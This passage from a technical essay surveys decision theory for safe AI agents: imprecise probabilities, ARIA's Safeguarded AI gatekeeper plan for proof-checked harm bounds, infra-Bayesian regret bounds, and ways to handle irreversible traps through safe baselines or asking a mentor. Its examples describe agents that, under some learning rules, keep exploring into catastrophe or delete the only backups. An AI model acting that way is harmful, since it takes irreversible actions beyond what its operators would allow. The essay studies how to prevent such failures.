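The same bet makes the agent abandon its own plan. At the start, the plan "take the bet whatever the report is" has a worst-case value of 2.5, because any q that makes heads unlikely after a match makes it likely after a mismatch. Once the report arrives, the agent considers only what can still happen, so the other possible report no longer offsets an unfavorable q. This dynamic inconsistency matters for assurance because a designer might prove a bound for the agent's initial plan, which the agent then doesn't follow.

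The agent could commit to its plan and ignore its later preferences. Alternatively, the designer can choose a credal set for which the conflict does not arise. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave the condition in 2003 and called it rectangularity. Take any three distributions in the set. The set must also contain the distribution that combines the first one's probability of a match with the second one's probabilities after a match and the third one's probabilities after a mismatch. The worst case of the whole plan then splits into steps:

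worst case now = min over p of Σ p(report) × (worst case after that report).

The agent can work backwards from the end, and a plan that is best at the start stays best later.

The original set for the coin is not rectangular, because the probability of heads is q after a match and 1 − q after a mismatch, so each determines the other. A rectangular set must let the two probabilities vary separately from 0 to 1. The overall probability of heads is their average, so it can also be anything from 0 to 1. To be consistent, the agent has to discard the information that the coin is fair, so it refuses the bet from the start.

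Engineers accept this extra pessimism in robust Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states and does not know the exact effects of its actions. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the main theory in 2005. Each pair of a state s and an action a has its own set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. With r(s, a) as the immediate reward and d as the discount factor, the value of a state is

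V(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s, a), of [r(s, a) + d Σ p(s′)V(s′)].

If a computer can quickly find the minimum over each set, solving this equation iteratively is almost as easy as solving the ordinary version without the minimum. If the sets for different states and actions depend on each other, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method.

Separate sets cannot represent some useful knowledge. Suppose the server agent is copying files to two disks and knows that exactly one is faulty, but not which. Each copy earns 15 on the good disk and loses 10 on the faulty one, so copying to both earns 5 for certain. If the designer gives each disk its own state and its own set, the model allows both disks to be faulty. The worst case for the two copies is then −20, so the agent makes neither copy.

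### Elga's case for sharp probabilities

Suppose an agent knows it will be offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one straight after the other. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, while Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Adam Elga used bets with these payoffs in 2010 to argue that credences (degrees of belief) should be sharp, meaning single numbers.

Bet A loses 10 if a coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and bet B has the payoffs reversed. Taking both bets earns 5 for certain, so refusing both seems irrational. A Bayesian who gives heads probability p never refuses both, because bet A's expected payoff, 15 − 25p, is positive when p is below 0.6, and bet B's, 25p − 10, is positive when p is above 0.4. But if p can be anything from 0 to 1, each bet on its own has a lower expectation of −10, so an agent that judges each bet separately by its worst case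 refuses both. Elga argued that no plausible decision rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both.

One reply is that the agent should judge its total payoff. After it takes bet A, its worst case is −10 if it stops there, but it is certain to gain 5 if it also takes bet B, so it takes bet B. If it looks ahead, it takes bet A too. Elga found this implausible for an agent that values every unit of money equally, because the appeal of bet B should not depend on an earlier bet. For a worst-case agent, however, the earlier bet matters because bet B removes the risk from bet A. This approach is difficult in practice, since a server agent that has run thousands of commands would have to keep track of how all their risks are related.

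The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other responses to Elga's argument. Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one existing rule does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied that this rule gives odd results in other cases, and that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both bets as long as it does not require it. They also noted that Elga's argument, if it worked, would show that no two goods can be incomparable, which seems too strong.

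Even if these replies succeed, they defend imprecise probability only as a model of belief. A designer who needs a definite policy still has to choose between judging whole plans, which the agent may later want to abandon, and using rectangular sets, which can make the agent refuse a certain gain.

### Harm bounds in the Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to bring this kind of uncertainty into engineering through its £59 million research programme, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), criticises the usual practice of testing a model on a finite set of prompts and releasing it if few answers are unsafe, because users may put the model into situations that no test covered. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible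 starting conditions.

In the proposed "gatekeeper" system, AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the environment and a safety requirement, such as a limit on the probability that someone is injured who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Other AI models would search for a proof that a given AI controller meets the requirement, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof.

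Dalrymple's modelling language was to include Knightian uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown, as well as Bayesian uncertainty, because some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, not even a uniform one. A draft list of research questions proposed closed, convex sets of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel had independently developed much the same structure in their work on infra-Bayesianism.

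The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund. ARIA cancelled the funding round for specialised machine learning. Under the new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

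The new thesis keeps both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in the modelling language, and still uses a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example requirement. It describes the move from ordinary to imprecise probabilistic models as one of the areas where the programme hopes to make progress before it ends in late 2027. A proven limit on harm will cover only the environments that the model allows, so experts will have to check the model as carefully as the proof.

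## Infra-Bayesian learning

In the Safeguarded AI plan, experts write the model of the environment before anyone deploys the AI. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of agents that learn an imprecise model from experience. Each hypothesis describes only part of the world, and the agent plans for the worst case in everything the hypothesis does not specify.

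### Why the true world is missing from the class

The server agent would need an exact model of the server, its users, the other programs on it and the agent itself to have the true environment among its hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) calls the obstacle irreflexivity, meaning that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis that is more computationally complex than the agent. Two agents cannot predict each other perfectly, because each would then have a perfect model of itself.

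*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related problem for learners that face each other. A strategy that does well against every strategy in a class may itself lie outside the class, so at least one of two such learners may meet an opponent that it never considered.

A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses don't include the true one may never settle on an answer, as the three coins showed. Its predictions can also be at their worst just before a change. Suppose, adapting Gelb's example with coin flips, that the server agent sees one harmless command, two hazardous ones, four harmless ones, eight hazardous ones and so on. At the end of each run, the Beta(1, 1) agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to another command of the same kind, but the next command is of the other kind.

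David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows by example that a proof of low regret within the class does not help. The class in the example contains every bandit, meaning every environment in which the distribution of the next observation depends only on the current action. Observations are 0 or 1. Action X always has a loss of 0 and action Y a loss of 1, so the agent should always choose X. Instead, it chooses Y while the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and switches permanently to X when the pattern breaks.

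In any bandit, chance soon breaks the alternating pattern of observations, so the agent chooses Y at most about 2.2 times on average. Over a long life, its regret per step is therefore close to zero in every environment in the class. But if the real observations alternate forever, perhaps because the server is idle every night and busy every day, the agent chooses Y forever.

Adding alternating patterns to the hypothesis class rules out this policy, but a similar policy can fail on another sequence, such as one with a 1 at every position not divisible by a square larger than 1. Matolcsi concedes that such a specific flaw seems contrived. The regret bound still allows it, and a sequence that is almost impossible under every hypothesis may be quite natural in the real world.

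### Partial models

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a model M assigns to each action a a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. An ordinary hypothesis is the special case in which every set has one member. An environment θ gives a single distribution θ(h)(a) for each history h and action a, and it is consistent with M if

θ(h)(a) ∈ M(a) for every h and a.

"Nature", the usual name for whatever determines the observations, can therefore pick a different member of the set at every step, based on anything the agent has done. Several models can be consistent with the same environment.

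Let f_M(a) be the lower expectation of the reward for action a under M, and let V_M be the highest f_M(a) over all actions. Someone who knew M, but not what nature would choose, could guarantee an average reward of V_M. The regret of a policy π over T steps is

Regret(π, M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of [T·V_M − expected total reward of π in θ].

V_M depends only on the model, whereas the comparison in ordinary regret depends on the agent's own history. Regret measured against V_M therefore remains meaningful when nature reacts to the agent. If an agent has low regret on every model in the class, its average reward is at least about the highest V_M among the models consistent with its environment.

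The sets M(a) do not depend on the past, so no action can permanently remove later options. The framework handles longer tasks as separate episodes, treating the whole policy for an episode as one action and the record of that episode as one observation. It does not cover effects that outlast an episode, such as the permanent deletion of backups.

### Choosing between two models

Suppose the server agent has two models. Under the calm model, the hazard probability of each command is between 0 and 0.01, and under the rough model it is between 0 and 0.1. The original payoffs give these lower expectations:

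| Model | Act | Ask | Refuse | V_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 8.9 | 6.9 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Rough | −1 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |

If no hazard probability exceeds 0.01, both models are consistent with the environment, and the agent has to average about 8.9. If any is higher, only the rough model is consistent, and an average of 5.8 is enough.

A simple rule achieves both over 10,000 commands. The agent acts until its total payoff falls more than 3,300 below 8.9 times the number of commands so far, and asks from then on. Under the calm model, 3,300 is about three standard deviations of the total, so the agent will rarely switch by mistake. Under the rough model, the agent has earned nearly 8.9 per command minus 3,300 in total when it switches, and it expects at least 5.8 per command afterwards. Its regret is at most about 3,400, or 0.34 per command. The regret grows with √T because the standard deviation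 does.

This holds even if the environment is adversarial and adapts to the agent's behavior. But the rule protects only the total payoff and does not limit how many hazardous commands the agent runs. If the first 1,000 commands are harmless and the hazard probability then jumps to 0.1, the agent runs about 440 more commands, about 44 of them hazardous, before it starts asking.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

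A larger class needs a general way to balance reward against information. Dylan Foster and coauthors introduced one for ordinary models in 2021, the decision-estimation coefficient, and Appel and Kosoy extended it to partial models. At each step the agent has an estimate M̄ of how its actions lead to observations, and it draws its action from a distribution p. One form of the coefficient is

dec_γ(M̄) = min over p, max over M, of [V_M − E f_M̄(a) − γ E D²(M̄(a) → M(a))],

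with both expectations over actions drawn from p. D is the Hellinger distance, whose square runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. When the estimate is a single distribution for each action, the arrow means the distance from it to the nearest member of M(a). This is zero if the model allows what the estimate predicts.

The coefficient is small if the agent can find a p that, for each model M, either earns nearly V_M or produces evidence against M. The number γ sets how much regret the agent will accept per unit of evidence.

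In the two-model example, suppose the agent estimates the hazard probability at 0.05 and asking reveals whether a command was hazardous. Asking has an expected payoff of 6.4, above the rough model's 5.8 but 2.5 below the calm model's 8.9. However, 0.05 is outside the calm model's range, at a squared distance of about 0.008 from its nearest value, 0.01. For γ above about 320, this evidence against the calm model outweighs the shortfall.

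The regret bound uses a related form of the coefficient. For a compact class, it equals

dec_ε(M̄) = min over γ > 0 of [max(dec_γ(M̄), 0) + γε²].

Let dec_ε be its largest value over all possible estimates. An algorithm called Estimations to Decisions chooses the best p for the current estimate at each step and discards models whose total distance from the estimates becomes too large. Its regret satisfies

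Regret ≤ 2T·dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total squared distance between the estimates and any true model, and α limits how much the estimates overstate the reward in total. Each limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If dec_ε shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term grows as √(βT).

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, though it is not tight. It implies that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep worst-case regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

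### A prediction market as the estimator

The term α is necessary because an estimate can be consistent with a true partial model and still be too high. Suppose an action earns at least 0.7 under a true model and actually earns 0.8, but the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The model allows each prediction, so the distance is zero, but the agent overestimates its reward by 0.1.

Appel and Kosoy's estimator deals with both kinds of error by imitating a prediction market. Each model has an imaginary bettor, and the market's prices are the estimated probabilities. If a model is true and the prices are outside its credal set, its bettor profits on average. A separate, pessimistic bettor profits when rewards are lower than the prices imply. The algorithm sets the prices so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Since no bettor can own more than everything, neither kind of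 error can continue for long. For N models,

β ≤ ln(2N/δ) and α ≤ √T (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With two models and δ = 0.05, β is about 4.4. If the estimate stayed at 0.05, the agent would discard the calm model after about 560 questions. After 10,000 commands, α is about 410 for rewards between 0 and 1. This is about 4.5 per command on the original payoff scale, so the general bound is much looser than the 0.34 from the simple rule.

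### Bounds of order √T and the cost of computing

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two classes. In robust linear bandits, each hypothesis z allows the distributions μ that satisfy a set of linear equations, F(a, z, μ) = 0. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is of the order of

Z(1/s + 1)R√(WT).

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values. The number s measures the angle at which the solutions meet the boundary of the set of distributions, and R measures how sensitive the equations are. The number of actions does not appear in the bound. Kosoy's earlier master's thesis, which she presented in *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024), had a bound that grew with Z² instead of Z.

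The other class covers episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, where each state and action has a credal set over the next state and reward. Over T episodes, the regret is of the order of H√(S³AT), again leaving out logarithmic factors. For H = 20, S = 10 and A = 3, with rewards scaled so that nature can hold an episode's expected reward to at most 1, this formula gives a regret of 0.1 per episode after about 120 million episodes.

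Neither result comes with an efficient algorithm. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published the first efficient algorithm with √T regret for a special case of robust linear bandits, in which actions and outcomes are points in balls. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of action and average outcome that it has learned are possible. It repeats the most promising action until the average outcome is clearly outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. It enlarges the ellipsoid only about log T times. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a T^(2/3) bound themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

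The special case is narrow, because the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes are probability distributions over a finite list instead of points in a ball. Learning can be hard even when finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy. It is still an open question whether an efficient algorithm exists for the episodic class.

When the agent has only a few actions, such as the server agent's three options, EXP3 already achieves √T regret against V_M. This is because EXP3 achieves √T regret against the best single action in hindsight, which earns at least V_M on average. The new theory matters when the agent chooses among a vast number of actions or among whole policies.

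### Updating without abandoning the plan

Rectangular sets stop an agent from abandoning its plan, but the agent loses useful knowledge. Infra-Bayesian updating instead keeps track of the reward the plan would have earned if the agent had observed something else.

Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), explain the method with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

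Always saying "tails" earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Naming the side the coin landed on earns 1 and 0.25, so always saying "tails" has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the agent simply updates each environment, "heads" and "tails" both have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan of saying "tails".

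The repair adds what the agent would have earned on average from the tails branch, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

| Answer when the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. In general, each member of the set becomes a pair (m, b), where m is a distribution multiplied by a weight and b is a constant. For each pair, the value of a plan is its expected reward under m, plus b. After an observation, the agent removes from m the histories that did not happen and adds their expected reward under the plan to b. It then rescales the whole set together. If the set has only one member, this update gives the same choices as Bayes' rule.

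The method also solves the problem with the earlier bet, which pays 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails. After the report of a match, taking the bet is worth 7.5q − 2.5, and the plan to take it after a mismatch contributes 5 − 7.5q. The total is 2.5 for every q, so the agent takes the bet without having to forget that the coin is fair. A bound that a designer proved for the initial plan therefore still applies to what the agent does. The agent's choice now depends on what it would have done in situations that never arose, so it has to remember the value of its plan in those situations.

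### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, which handles simple problems without states. In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but no prior over whether the world is risky.

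| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent did disastrously with a badly wrong prior, but with a correct one it did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case rule in risky worlds and much better in safe ones. In the typical safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was as large as if it had chosen the worse arm 99 times. The prior had to be very wrong for the Bayesian to do badly. The reported regrets imply a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, so a Bayesian who knew which arm gave the higher reward would avoid that arm if it put the probability of a risky world above about 4%.

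Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. Extending the agent to tasks with several steps and larger sets of hypotheses remains future work.

### How much pessimism remains

Kosoy writes that infra-Bayesianism assumes the worst only of what is "not only unknown but unknowable". This is a reply to the objection that an agent that always expected the worst would never leave the house for fear of a meteor. The agent can have a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the probability of a disaster, and it can learn that this hypothesis holds. In the two-model example, the agent keeps acting if the calm model is true, even though the rough model is also true.

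This answer usually relies on a prior over partial models. The standard infra-Bayesian agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ ζ(M) × (worst-case expected reward of π under M),

where ζ(M) is the prior weight of the model M. Kosoy argues that such a prior needs a weaker assumption than an ordinary one. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all cheap to compute is certain that the world is cheap to compute, which is false. The infra-Bayesian assumes only that the world has some simple properties that the agent can exploit. Appel and Kosoy's bounds hold for every model in the class without any weights, but someone still has to choose the class.

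Matolcsi concludes that the guarantees proved so far for general environments are "pretty weak". The policy that failed on 0, 1, 0, 1 can still have low regret when the class consists of partial models. Suppose each observation of 1 now has a loss of 10, in addition to the loss of 1 for action Y. If nature had enough control to produce the alternating sequence, it could cause a greater loss by always producing 1s. The worst case therefore never involves the sequence that triggers the flaw, so the regret bound does not rule the flaw out.

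Partial models do help with the sequence based on squares. In one such model, every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0 and nature chooses the rest. Nature can cause an average loss of about 6.67 by putting a 1 everywhere else. If the policy chooses Y whenever it sees the sequence based on squares, that sequence causes a larger average loss of about 7.08, with 6.08 from the observations and 1 from Y. An agent with low regret on this model therefore cannot have the flaw, even though the model describes only part of the sequence.

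The guarantee weakens when the agent has more good luck than any of its true models explain. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. After enough pleasant surprises, its total reward is so far above the guaranteed level that it could touch the stove again without violating the bound. Likewise, after many unexpectedly easy jobs, the server agent could start using a command again even though it knows the command is harmful.

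One possible remedy is to add models in which the average harm from everything the agent does not understand is limited. But a limit over a fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer, and testing a limit over the agent's whole life may take half that life.

In comments on the essay, Kosoy describes touching the stove as exploration, which any learner needs, and points out that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answers that this agent has already explored the stove many times, and that the weather should not cancel what it learned. Kosoy concedes that the regret bound allows the agent to touch the stove, but expects a natural algorithm to do so only if some plausible hypothesis predicts a benefit. She suggests a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true model, but later withdraws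 it because two models can both be true without having an optimal policy in common.

They also disagree about whether a class of models can be rich enough to explain most good luck and still fit inside an agent. Kosoy considers this a natural assumption, partly because simple deep-learning algorithms work across so many fields. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can settle by theory what a realistic class would look like. The 2025 bounds and the 2026 algorithm show how fast, and in one case with how little computation, an agent can reach the worst-case value of a true model. They do not limit what the agent may do once it exceeds that value.

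## Irreversible actions and the need for a known safe option

The infra-Bayesian regret bounds do not cover actions whose effects outlast an episode, such as deleting the only backups. No learning method can guarantee much about such actions without some information about them in advance, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Heaven and hell

The proof uses the pair of environments that introduced the idea of a trap. In environment 1, action a leads to the highest reward forever and action b to the lowest, and in environment 2 the outcomes are swapped. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which introduced AIXI, calls the two outcomes heaven and hell.

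Let total reward run from 0 to 1. Every policy, randomised or not, takes a first with some probability q. Since the agent has seen nothing yet, q is the same in both environments. The best policy earns 1 in each, so

regret in environment 1 = 1 − q, and regret in environment 2 = q.

The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Choosing by a coin toss gives a regret of exactly 1/2 in both environments. The agent learns which environment it is in from the first reward, but by then it can't undo its choice. With ten actions, only one of which leads to heaven, the same argument gives a regret of at least 0.9 in some environment.

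Therefore, no method can guarantee low regret over a class that contains such a pair, however long the agent runs or however much computing power it has. Experience doesn't help if it fits both environments equally well, as a log does when none of its commands touched the backups.

A Bayesian agent still has a definite choice. If it gives environment 1 a weight of 0.99, it takes a, and its average regret under the prior is 0.01. But if it is in environment 2, its regret is 1.

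Adding a third action with a known value can lower the worst-case regret. If the action earns s in both environments, its regret is 1 − s in both, and the lowest worst-case regret becomes the smaller of 1/2 and 1 − s. For example, an agent that knows refusing earns 0.9 can guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, but only because someone told it the value of refusing.

### Agents that try everything

One response is to judge the agent more leniently. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence* suggests counting the fatal first move as a single wrong decision, instead of counting all the reward lost because of it, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. Theorists later developed a similar standard called asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every computable environment, the agent eventually does about as well as any agent could from its current position. An agent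 in hell meets this standard because its actions there make no difference.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even asymptotic optimality is dangerous. If the true environment has no heaven, meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, then for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or lose the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

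To see why, suppose the server agent has tried a risky command n times and will never try it again, although it keeps getting the chance. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but grants maximal reward forever after try n + 1. In that environment the agent would fall short of the optimum forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try again, and the same argument applies after every further try. If each try has at least probability ε of causing a disaster, the chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. With ε at 1%, this bound is about 5% after 300 tries.

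Here the agent never stops exploring because it imagines a heaven it might still find, whereas an agent with a dogmatic prior doesn't explore because it imagines a hell. The result applies to Thompson sampling and BayesExp, but not to AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the change will never come. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the expected value of another try is at most 0.455, so the agent does better by staying with the first action. If the change then comes at step 200,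 the agent never gets the higher reward. Cohen and colleagues consider such caution reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

The usual way to exclude traps is to assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the standard positive result, that an agent can learn any class of such environments if each has finitely many states. The essay describes traps as an open question for both classical and infra-Bayesian theory.

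*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes another common approach, which divides the agent's life into episodes. Either the environment resets after each episode, or regret is measured with earlier mistakes taken as given, as in ordinary regret. Algorithms that achieve low regret in this second sense for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

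Recoverability is a reasonable assumption for a server with a second copy of its backups elsewhere. If restoring the backups takes as long as running 10,000 commands, an agent that deletes them loses 1% of a working life of a million commands, and a smaller share of a longer one. Without the second copy, the loss is permanent. Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming recoverability is therefore riskier than making other simplifying assumptions. An algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically if there are any.

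Engineers can also try to make the assumption true. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a "Reversibility Shield" for agents that learn without resets. The shield estimates the probability that a recovery policy could return the agent to its starting states, giving less weight to slower returns. The agent follows its own policy only while this estimate is above a threshold. But the estimate relies on an oracle that labels the states from which the agent cannot return, so someone must already be able to recognise them.

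### A safe baseline or a safe action

If some mistakes are permanent, the designer can give the agent a baseline policy known to be safe. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, find that methods of this kind generally also assume that the harm in any one step is bounded and that the baseline stays below the permitted level of harm by a known margin, or slack. The agent uses this slack to explore.

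For example, if the server's baseline has a hazard rate of 0.001 and the limit is 0.005, the agent can try an unknown command with probability 0.004 at each step, even if that command is certain to be hazardous. This is acceptable if each hazard does limited damage. But at that rate the agent has a 98% chance of running the command within 1,000 steps, which is unacceptable if the command wipes the only backups. Conformal policy control avoids this because it gives zero probability to any action that the baseline never takes. As a result, it can never find out whether such an action would be useful.

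Liaw and Plaut study an agent that knows only one safe action. At each step it can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy does well in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what would have happened if it had committed.

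They prove that an agent that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Their algorithm commits only in a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops wherever the results show that committing does harm. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its average regret shrinks to zero, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

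Caution does not help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose an agent faces T situations, each at distance T from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 each time, or 1 − LT. A single commitment risks a regret of LT − 1, while never committing risks a regret of T. No algorithm can then guarantee that average regret will shrink, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should always abstain.

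### Asking someone who knows

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets the agent hand any decision to an advisor and watch what it does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must take an action that is optimal in the long run with probability above ε. The advisor can otherwise be mediocre. The agent has N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and one of them must be true.

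The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis to act on from time to time. Like the Bayesian guardrail, it discards implausible hypotheses, here those whose probability falls below a threshold η. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it usually delegates to the advisor.

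If d is the discount factor and total reward runs from 0 to 1, then for d close enough to 1,

regret ≤ C [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(τ + 1)]^(1/4) (1 − d)^(1/4).

Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions and τ measures how bad a non-fatal mistake can be. An agent that looks 16 times further ahead has half the regret bound and needs about twice as many delegations. The number of delegations is limited because each one is expected to provide a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true, and the total amount to learn is limited. The algorithm starts with equal weights on the hypotheses, but this bound holds under each of them. The agent may still discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1).

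Suppose the server agent often needs disk space and has two hypotheses about deleting old backups: either deletion is harmless and the advisor does it 10% of the time, or it is ruinous and the advisor never does it. The agent starts with even odds, has an η of 0.01, and delegates whenever it would otherwise have deleted the backups. After 44 delegations without a deletion, the harmless hypothesis falls below 0.01, and the agent gives up on deleting backups. If deletion is harmless, the agent has only about a 1% chance of giving it up this way, and doing so loses it some convenience.

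If the advisor deletes the backups even once, the probability assigned to the hypothesis that deleting them is ruinous drops to zero, and the agent starts deleting them itself. A single mistake by the advisor can therefore cause further damage, because the agent learns to repeat it.

Kosoy's result covers only finitely many states. Cohen and colleagues allow any computable environment. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to defer to a mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps and a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee explores safely, but when it acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly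 and walk into a trap. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is meant to reduce this risk.

An agent with a safe mentor can still cause a catastrophe if there is too much to ask about. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the next. It proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

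Two added assumptions make a positive result possible without a Bayesian prior. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent asks for help unless the mentor has already taken the planned action in a similar enough situation. The first assumption limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the harm from each. Together they ensure that the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's shrinks to zero as the time horizon grows.

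Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to an agent that must also earn reward. Its regret and its number of questions over T steps both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1, and about 530,000 for n = 10.

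The agent must also judge similarity correctly. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by one word from one that deletes the backups. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good representation would place such cases far apart, and that the agent needs only to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. They acknowledge that doing this reliably remains an open problem.

### A command that wipes the backups

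The server's disk is filling up, and the agent is considering a command that deletes a folder of old backups. Running it has a payoff of 10 if other copies exist and −100,000 if these are the only copies. Asking and refusing have the same payoffs as before. None of the 1,000 logged commands deleted any backups.

| Approach | What the designer supplies | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, one hazard rate for all commands | A Beta(1, 1) prior | Asks, but would delete after about 33,000 harmless commands of other kinds |
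| Bayesian, separate rate for deletions | A prior probability that these are the only copies | Deletes if it is below 0.00003, whatever the log contains |
| Conformal prediction, calibrated on deletions only | Labelled deletions, of which there are none | Gets a set with both labels, and refuses under the max-min rule |
| Conformal policy control | A safe baseline that never deletes backups | Never deletes them |
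| Minimax regret, from the payoffs alone | The payoffs for asking and refusing | Asks |
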